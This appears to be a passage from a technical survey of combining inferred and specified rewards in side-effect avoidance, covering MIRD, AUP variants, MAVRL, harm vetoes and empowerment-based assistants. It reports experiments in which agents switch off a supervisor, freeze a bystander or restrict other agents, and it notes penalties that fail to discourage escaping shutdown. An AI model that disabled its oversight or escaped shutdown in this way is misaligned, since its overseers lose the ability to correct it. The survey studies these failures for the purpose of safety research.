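Repeating this with new values of $b$ gives the whole distribution. If one input favors cake, the other favors toast, and $b$ is 0.7, the resulting reward leads a noisily rational agent to make cake about 70% of the time.

The main theorem says that every reward $\theta$ in the distribution leads to behavior in between the two inputs. If $F$ again stands for expected feature totals, then

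$$F(\theta)=\alpha F(\theta^1)+(1-\alpha)F(\theta^2)\quad\text{for some }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This holds because MIRD's form of inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that leads to the same feature totals as the demonstrations, which are a mixture of the two behaviors. If both input rewards lead to the same total for some feature, every mixture does too, so MIRD satisfies the strong version of the agreement requirement.

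Adding the weights of two rewards can lead a robot to do something that neither reward would lead it to do alone. Suppose one plan makes a cake, another makes toast, and both leave the vase whole. A third plan makes nine tenths of each dish and breaks the vase. A robot rewarded only for cake chooses the first plan, and one rewarded only for toast chooses the second. If we add the rewards, the third plan is worth 1.8 and the others 1, so the robot breaks the vase. The paper proves this with a similar abstract example.

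A second theorem guarantees that optimizing any reward from MIRD's distribution scores at least as well on the true reward as optimizing the worse of the two input rewards. This is because the true reward is a weighted sum of features, so its value for a mixture of the two inputs' behaviors lies between its values for each. The guarantee offers little protection when both inputs are bad. If both would have the robot break the vase, so would every reward in the distribution.

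MIRD also excludes most rewards that take some weights from one input reward and the rest from the other. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", includes these mixtures by simulating agents that follow them, whereas MIRD simulates only agents that follow one of the two inputs. This makes the true reward more likely to be in the distribution, but the number of mixtures doubles with each feature whose weight differs between the inputs, reaching 1,024 with ten such features. MIRD-IF also satisfies only the weak version of the agreement requirement.

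### Pausing before options disappear

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then use the combined distribution to decide which options the robot should protect. They adapt AUP, with rewards drawn from the distribution in place of random auxiliary rewards, and count only losses:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big].$$

The other change concerns when the penalty applies. Ordinary AUP subtracts the penalty from the reward, so when the robot considers a plan, it counts the penalties for all the steps ahead and may never begin. Here the robot works out its action values $Q(s,a)$ without any penalty, and subtracts the impact only when it picks its next action:

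$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big(Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)\big).$$

The robot can therefore start on a plan that will eventually have a large impact, and stop just before the action that would destroy an option. It is then meant to ask for more information about the reward and continue. If it doesn't know whether Alice wants cake or toast, it can make dough, which both require, and then wait.

This approach is a better fit than ordinary AUP for an agent that can ask questions, but it has drawbacks. A robot that doesn't plan for its own pauses may stop at a bad point, which is more harmful during surgery than while making dough. Counting only losses also removes AUP's penalty for escaping shutdown.

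### The cooking tests

The researchers compared MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods in a gridworld kitchen with jars of flour. The robot can irreversibly turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. One of the simpler methods adds the two sets of weights, another uses a Gaussian distribution around their average, and a third takes random weighted averages of the two. The last two consider every combination that takes each weight from one set or the other, and either take random weighted averages of these combinations or pick one with equal odds. Each method supplied rewards to the modified AUP planner, with five random seeds.

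In one test, the first input reward gave cake a weight of 3, toast 0, and pasta 1, while the second gave toast 3, cake 0, and pasta 1. In another test, one input was a designer's reward that gave cake a weight of 1, and the other came from RLSP. The kitchen already contained a cake that a person had probably made, so RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 for cake and almost zero for the other features.

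| Method | Agreement requirement met | Cake against toast | RLSP and designer both favor cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | medium | makes cake or toast | makes cake |
| Averages of the two inputs | medium | makes dough | makes cake |
| MIRD | strong | makes dough | makes cake |
| Gaussian | none | keeps the flour | doesn't make cake |
| Averages of all mixtures | weak | keeps the flour | makes cake |
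| Equal odds on all mixtures | weak | keeps the flour | makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | weak | keeps the flour | makes cake |

It isn't clear which behavior is right when cake conflicts with toast. Neither input favors pasta, so if we trust what they agree on, the robot should make dough. But both inputs might favor the wrong dish, in which case the true reward favors only pasta and the robot should keep the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the same setup both ways, and the methods that passed one version failed the other. A robot can't fully trust what its sources agree on and also guard against both being wrong. The researchers recommend MIRD when the robot has to act on the reward distribution, and MIRD-IF when including the true reward in that distribution matters more.

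The Gaussian method was too cautious in the test with RLSP. Its distribution for the weight on cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves about a 22% chance that cake is bad. The robot therefore made no cake, although both sources favored it.

A further test varied the strength of the inputs. One input gave toast a weight of 1, while the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The researchers wanted the robot to make dough and stop. Adding the weights always led it to make toast, because toast had the larger weight. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast, since they compare behaviors and depend less on the size of the weights. They sometimes led the robot to do nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step can give dough a negative weight. MIRD did better here than MIRD-IF, whose mixtures lean slightly toward toast because two of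 the four ways to combine the toast and cake weights favor toast and only one favors cake.

This matters for RLSP, whose weights can be much smaller than a designer's, as the 0.1 for cake was. But only one test used a reward from RLSP, and in that test both inputs favored cake. The researchers wrote all the conflicting rewards by hand. The planner also never asked any questions, so the tests show that the robot pauses in the right place but not what it gains by pausing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left learning from questions to future work, along with larger environments, where running inverse reinforcement learning for every sample could take too much computation.

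MIRD may also be a poor fit for RLSP, because it treats a conflict as a sign that a source is wrong, while an instruction and the state of the room often conflict even when both are right. Suppose Alice asks the robot to throw out a stack of old newspapers. RLSP may infer that she wants to keep them, because she hasn't thrown them out herself. Many of the rewards in MIRD's distribution would then favor keeping them, and the robot would probably stop to ask about the instruction she had just given. That is safer than ignoring the evidence, but a robot that understood why people give instructions would usually follow the instruction, because it is newer evidence of what she wants.

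### Learning one reward from many kinds of feedback

More recent work mostly returns to multiplying likelihoods, on a larger scale. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train a neural network to estimate one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. The network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, and the target is the usual Bayesian product:

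$$p(R\mid\text{all feedback})\propto p(R)\prod_m p(\text{feedback of type }m\mid R).$$

The likelihoods determine how much each kind of feedback counts, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight like $\lambda$ above. The designer still has to say how noisy each kind is, or have the method estimate it.

On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, MAVRL scored 100, 100 and 95.3 in three gridworlds when it used all four kinds of feedback. Averaging separately trained rewards scored 54.9, 94.1 and 47.3. But in a simulated lunar lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, compared with 93.5 for all four kinds together. Some of the gain from combining feedback came from having more of it in total. When the researchers held the total fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the gridworlds.

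They also tested what happens when one model of the evidence is wrong. For example, they made the demonstrations nearly random while the method still assumed a near-perfect demonstrator. In the two gridworlds with results in the main text, MAVRL kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. With corrupted demonstrations, it kept only 38% in one and 50% in the other, about the same as when all four kinds of evidence were corrupted. This is probably because the method treats every step of a demonstration as deliberate, so bad demonstrations count as very strong evidence.

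These tests cover noisy and badly calibrated feedback, but not sources that consistently favor different rewards, as Alice's words and her meals do. Baur and colleagues also simulated all the feedback. They mention that it is important to know when kinds of feedback conflict, and the network's variance may help show this, but the method doesn't yet use it to ask for more feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also models each kind of feedback as a noisy choice based on the same reward weights. It adds a way to select the environments and feedback that narrow those weights down most, which helps when the evidence is incomplete but would not correct a wrong model of one source.

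Neither approach includes the state of the world or a designer's specified reward among its sources. Adding them would be simple in principle, since MAVRL accepts any evidence that has a likelihood, and RLSP provides one for the state of the world and inverse reward design provides one for the specified reward. But MAVRL's robustness seems to come from good sources outweighing a bad one. If the robot has only these two sources and they disagree, there is no third source to outweigh the one that is wrong.

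## Letting inferred preferences decide which tasks to protect

Adding an inferred reward to an instruction, or sampling rewards between the two as MIRD does, means trading one off against the other when deciding what the robot should do. Evidence about preferences can also be used to decide how much it matters that each later task stays possible. A uniform task distribution weights all tasks equally, but evidence about Alice could shift most of the weight to tasks that need the vase. The robot would still take its current task from the specified reward.

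### Proposals for a full combination

Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the task distribution $F$ from human feedback, for example by having people compare pieces of behavior. The future task reward would keep its form, and only the weights $F(i)$ would change. People would say which tasks they are likely to want, and the goal distances would determine how much each outcome hinders those tasks. If people often request flowers, any way of losing the vase would reduce the agent's reward more, including accidents that nobody thought of.

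The same paper also suggests the reverse, using the future task reward as a prior for a reward learned from people. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that human oversight alone can teach an agent to avoid side effects, because the result depends on how varied the supervised situations are. They don't say how the prior would work, but a natural reading is that it would be centered on the future task reward, much as RLSP's prior can be centered on the specified reward. The learned reward would then follow people's feedback where they have given it, and elsewhere the agent would fall back on keeping its options open.

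Turner and colleagues admit that the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over true rewards in the delayed specification game is hard to specify, and they regard existing side-effect methods as policies that do reasonably well without knowing $\mathcal{D}$. If RLSP supplied a posterior $p(\theta\mid s_0)$ over Alice's reward weights, it could replace $\mathcal{D}$. Used alone, the posterior would carry over RLSP's bias toward leaving things as they are, because the mean reward in the game would be the average inferred reward. A designer could instead keep the specified reward as the mean reward and use the posterior only to decide which abilities are worth preserving.

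No published experiment appears to test any of these three proposals. Shah and colleagues tested relative reachability only as an alternative to RLSP. The closest experiment is the cooking test in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave a planner with a modified AUP penalty a distribution that mixed rewards from RLSP and a designer. But the distribution's spread came from the mixing, because RLSP had supplied only a single estimate.

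### Why a single estimate is not enough

Suppose an intact vase is equally likely to be worth $+1$ to Alice, because she loves it, or $-1$, because it is an ugly present she would be glad to see gone. Its average worth is 0, so a robot that acts on the average has no reason to walk around it.

Suppose that Alice will tell the robot the truth later. If the vase is still whole, the robot can keep it when it is worth $+1$ and get rid of it when it is worth $-1$. The expected result is $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0=0.5$. If the robot has already broken the vase, the result is 0 in both cases. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the expected result by 0.5, even though the vase's average worth is 0.

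In general, if the vase's unknown worth is $w$, breaking it forfeits $\mathbb{E}[\max(w,0)]$, which is about $0.4\sigma$ if $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The earlier threshold was 0.77 times the permanent loss, so for a loss of 0.5, the shortcut through the vase would have to gain more than 0.38. It gains only 0.14, so the robot would take the detour.

Relying on the most probable reward can mislead the robot in another way. In the earlier example, watching Alice cross her room once raised the robot's probability that she was careful from 10% to 20%. The most probable reward is still the careless one, which gives the vase no weight. But a careful Alice would lose 4 if the vase broke, so at 20% the expected loss from breaking it is 0.8. Averaging the candidate rewards would account for this loss, because neither assigns a positive value to breaking the vase.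 Averaging fails in the example of the ugly present, where the candidates disagree about the sign.

In this way, a posterior could protect the far-away vase that RLSP's robot walked through. Alice's route gave no evidence about that vase, so the posterior on its weight would be almost as wide as the prior, and option value would still favor leaving the vase alone. The robot would follow the evidence where the state of the room provides it, and otherwise behave much as it does under an impact penalty.

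It would also have the faults of an impact penalty there. If all the weights have the same prior, the robot protects junk as carefully as vases when it has no evidence about either. Losses can also add up across features. An action that permanently settles 20 features of the room, each with an independent unknown weight, forfeits about $8\sigma$, which may be more than the task is worth. How cautious the robot is then depends on the choice of $\sigma$. Uncertainty about the weights also doesn't protect features that the designer left off RLSP's list, because those features have no weights.

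### A constructed example with a battery

Even a good posterior has to be combined with some measure of change, and the measures differ in how they treat gains. This invented example borrows its objects from RLSP's battery world. A robot can deliver the last stored battery to a toy train. If it does nothing, the train stops for good. Four later tasks are possible, and each is worth 1 if the robot can still do it and 0 if it can't.

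| Later task | After doing nothing | After delivering the battery | Uniform weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | possible | possible | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Use the stored battery | possible | impossible | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Give a ride on the running train | impossible | possible | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Sweep the floor | possible | possible | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Delivering the battery gives up one task and gains another. The table below scores that exchange in three ways, always compared with doing nothing.

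| Measure of change | Uniform weights | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 0 | +0.40 |
| Losses only | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Absolute change | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The signed change adds the gain and subtracts the loss, as the option value in the delayed specification game does. With the inferred weights it is $0.45-0.05=0.40$, so the robot delivers the battery. Relative reachability and the future task reward with its baseline filter count only losses. The inferred weights reduce that loss from 0.25 to 0.05 but give the robot no positive reason to act. It would deliver the battery only if the reward from its own task, or a separate inferred reward, outweighed the remaining loss.

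AUP takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalizes gains as well as losses, which makes the inferred weights useless for this decision. They lower the penalty for using up the battery by 0.20 and raise the penalty for saving the train by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. If stronger evidence raised the train's weight to 0.60, with the battery's still at 0.05, the total would rise to 0.65. The surer the robot was that people wanted the train to run, the more AUP would penalize it for keeping the train running. The weights still help prevent unwanted losses such as breaking the vase, for which the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.40 under all three measures.

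However, signed change is not a safe default, because it would also reward the robot for taking the sushi from the man in the restaurant and for escaping shutdown. In one small experiment comparing the two measures, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from AUP in the levels with the crate and the pacing person, and the agent behaved exactly as before. Their printed formula probably has a sign error, because it rewards the agent for *losing* abilities and so should have encouraged it to jam the crate. In any case, neither level resembles the train example, where people want the agent to bring about a gain.

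### Whose abilities count

The robot in the battery example could put the battery on a shelf that only it can reach and lose nothing, like the robot that pocketed the key to the toolshed. Inferring Alice's preferences correctly doesn't fix this if the robot then measures its own ability to satisfy them.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace the agent's own future value with that of others. In their basic setting the agent finishes its task, and then other agents act in the state it leaves behind. The agent has a probability distribution $P(V)$ over value functions, where each $V(s)$ says how well somebody could do from state $s$. It gets a bonus on reaching a terminal state $s'$, so its reward for that last step is

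$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much it values itself and others. The undiscounted future task reward is a special case in which every $V$ is the agent's own optimal value for some goal. The general form allows for people with different bodies, skills and habits.

Replacing the sum with $\min_V V(s')$ makes the agent plan for whoever would do worst. Replacing $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$ gives no credit for improving on the starting state $s_0$, so the agent avoids harm but isn't rewarded for helping. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with in turn. Under the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst case, the first agent minimizes the distance for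 the agent who is furthest away. Under the version that counts only harm, the first agent leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of the others.

Their main tests use a gridworld called Craft-World, where agents collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, and build a box there. An agent that ignores others takes the key with it when it leaves. With a small caring coefficient, it returns the key on its way out. With a large one, it also brings extra wood and a second hammer to the factory and leaves the key by the door where the next agent will enter. This takes more work than it saves the other agent.

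In a further version two agents act at the same time, and the second follows a fixed routine. The first agent now receives a share of the reward it expects the other to be getting:

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(r_{ij})\,r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s'),$$

where $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that agent $i$ has the reward function $r^{(i)}_j$. With $\alpha_1=1$, the results were as follows.

| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
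|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | returns the key after use | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds $1/90\approx 0.011$. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 and raises the other's by the same amount, so it requires a coefficient above 1. A very slight concern for the other agent therefore produced nearly all of the benefit. That is encouraging, though the size of the benefit depends on the designers' choice to penalize the second agent by 100 if it cannot finish.

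Concern for one person can hurt another. In a third environment, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 reward each time somebody walks through it. If the first agent gives the gardener's losses a weight of 1, it goes around the garden. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 reward to build a fence, because each further trespass would count as 200. The third agent then has to take the long way too. The first agent restricts the third agent's movements because of these weights, even though nobody told it to restrict anyone.

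Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that an agent may put off finishing its task to avoid the penalty for its effects on others. They prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. They also note that different people's values may lie on very different scales, and that the coefficients can correct for this only if somebody knows the right ones.

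The largest gap is the distribution $P(V)$, which the experiments assume. The paper suggests that designers might get it by observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing. RLSP looks like another possible source. Each candidate set of weights $\theta$ comes with a model of how Alice would act on it, and so with a value function for Alice herself. Averaging these value functions over the posterior would protect *her* ability to get what she probably wants, so hiding the battery would count as a loss. This idea is also untested.

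### Random rewards applied to another person

A robot may be able to protect people's abilities without knowing what they want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses AUP's random auxiliary rewards twice. Its environment is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash adjacent vats, some of which may hold a trapped person, but neither the vats nor the people affect the specified reward.

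As it explores, the agent learns an action value $Q_i$ for each of $N$ random rewards. It then computes a side-effect penalty for itself and an "empathy" term for the other person:

$$R_{\text{nse}}=\frac1N\sum_i\big|\min\big(0,\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|,\qquad R_{\text{emp}}=\frac1N\sum_i\big(Q_i(s^{\text{others}},a)-Q_i(s^{\text{others}},\varnothing)\big).$$

The penalty counts only losses, while the empathy term counts both gains and losses and evaluates the same $Q_i$ as if the agent were in the other person's location. During training, the agent can fall into a vat and stay stuck until the episode ends, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal. Smashing an occupied vat therefore produces a large gain in the empathy term. The table shows the shares of vats left intact and people rescued at the end of training.

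| World | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the route | 4% whole | 99.5% whole | 1% whole | 99% whole |
| Occupied vat on the route | 99% rescued | 0.3% rescued | 100% rescued | 99.8% rescued |
| Occupied vat off the route | 0% rescued | 0% rescued | 99.8% rescued | 99.8% rescued |
| Several vats, one detour | 3.5% rescued | 0% rescued | 100% rescued | 99.7% rescued |

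With only the task reward, the agent rescues people whose vats are in its way, because it smashes the vats to get past. The penalty stops the smashing, and so also stops the rescues. As in the battery example, but now in an actual experiment, the agent needed a measure that credits gains before it would accept a loss for somebody's sake. Because the signed term applies only to other people and the agent's own term counts only losses, the agent also isn't rewarded for increasing its own abilities.

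The drawings of the agent's routes suggest the method worked better than it did. In a world with a C-shaped arrangement and nobody trapped, 67% of the vats survived with both terms, compared with 50% under the task reward alone, so the agent often still broke one. The trapped person also never moves, and the method assumes that what would be good for the agent in that position is good for the person. That is true of someone drowning, but the agent would also rescue a person who had climbed into an empty vat to hide, because random rewards contain no evidence about what this particular person wants. Inferred rewards could provide that evidence, but the researchers chose random ones partly because inferring other people's rewards seemed too slow and complex.

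### Protecting a person's future with a veto

A large enough task reward can always outweigh a signed bonus. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) therefore makes the other person's prospects a constraint. In its small test world, people ask for water, and the agent must serve each request within two steps. The designer scores the outcome for the recipient as 1 for no harm, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoned water.

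Immediate grades are not enough. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent carries on with its own task, nothing bad happens at that moment, so the immediate grade is 1. One step later, it can only hand over poison or miss the request. Replacing the water now would keep a harmless choice open. The method therefore grades an action by the least harm the agent can still guarantee afterwards:

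$$g(s,a)=\min\Big\{\ell(s,a),\;\min_{s'}\max_b g(s',b)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the immediate grade, the inner minimum selects the worst state $s'$ that might follow, and the maximum selects the agent's best response $b$. Carrying on now scores 0.2, while replacing the water scores 1. This applies the future task idea to the recipient, with harm in place of a list of tasks.

The agent may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none do. The paper shows why a penalty would be weaker. If serving a request is worth 3 and the penalty for harm is $c$, the agent prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds $3+c$. A penalty of 1,000 therefore fails once that reward exceeds 1,003. In a test with five runs, the agent learned its scores under a supervisor in a world of two people, then acted alone in a world of four while the reward for its own task rose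 from 2 to 60. Harm stayed at the level that no policy could avoid.

That guarantee holds only if the model of what each action leads to is correct. It also wouldn't help with the vase that is worth $+1$ or $-1$, because a veto requires deciding whether losing the vase would be harmful. A designer could reserve vetoes for indisputable harms and rely on option value for everything doubtful.

The paper also identifies a risk in learning $F$ from several kinds of feedback. If one source rates everything as fine and supplies three eighths of the training signal, the grade for a missed request rises from 0.2 to the threshold of 0.5. The paper proposes training the grades only on what happens to the recipient. The veto also doesn't protect the supervisor. In a variant where the agent can switch the supervisor off during training, it does so when the reward for helping falls below about 82% of the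 reward for its own task.

### Assistants that increase people's empowerment

Harm grades and posteriors both depend on somebody's view of what matters. Empowerment-based assistance is meant to avoid that dependence by increasing how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. A robot that only counts outcomes may give people useless switches, as the earlier example showed, but recent work has applied empowerment to real software.

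Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to write the obvious parts of a program and then stop. They measure a person's empowerment at a point in the text by the mutual information between the next token they write (a word or piece of a word) and the text that follows. It can't exceed the entropy of that token, which is a measure of how unpredictable it is:

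$$I(\ell^{H}_{n+1};\ell^+\mid \ell_{1:n})\le H(\ell^{H}_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

Typing text that anyone could predict gives a programmer little influence. The researchers took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to find the longest predictable continuation. They trained the assistant to produce only that continuation, which leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

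In simulations where another language model played the programmer, a small assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use it than an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. All the problems were programming puzzles, and a programmer can delete a bad suggestion, so the study tests whether an assistant leaves choices to people but provides little evidence about permanent damage.

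*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI assistants support people's agency, includes a related test in which a student asks for guidance on a question but doesn't want to be told the answer. The assistant scores well if it helps without revealing the answer. The benchmark's rationale cites both empowerment and POWER, since learning leaves the student better able to influence what happens later.

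These methods serve one person at a time. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander. Their gridworlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes out of the way or into it. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that moved at random.

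| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the lower two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant with an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander will wander about, so it has less reason to interfere.

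Any plan to let inferred preferences decide which tasks to protect has a problem, because a posterior about one person's preferences gives no weight to other people's tasks, however accurate it is. Inferring preferences from the state of a home would work somewhat better, because everyone who lives there has left traces in it, but it would still miss the preferences of a guest who arrived this morning.

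Some of these failures depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner. The bystander counts as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. But people might well blame a helper that could have freed someone with no downside and didn't, and a do-nothing baseline can't account for that.

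Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher share than in the main tests. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weights both people equally, and the researchers know of no ground truth for choosing other weights. The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.
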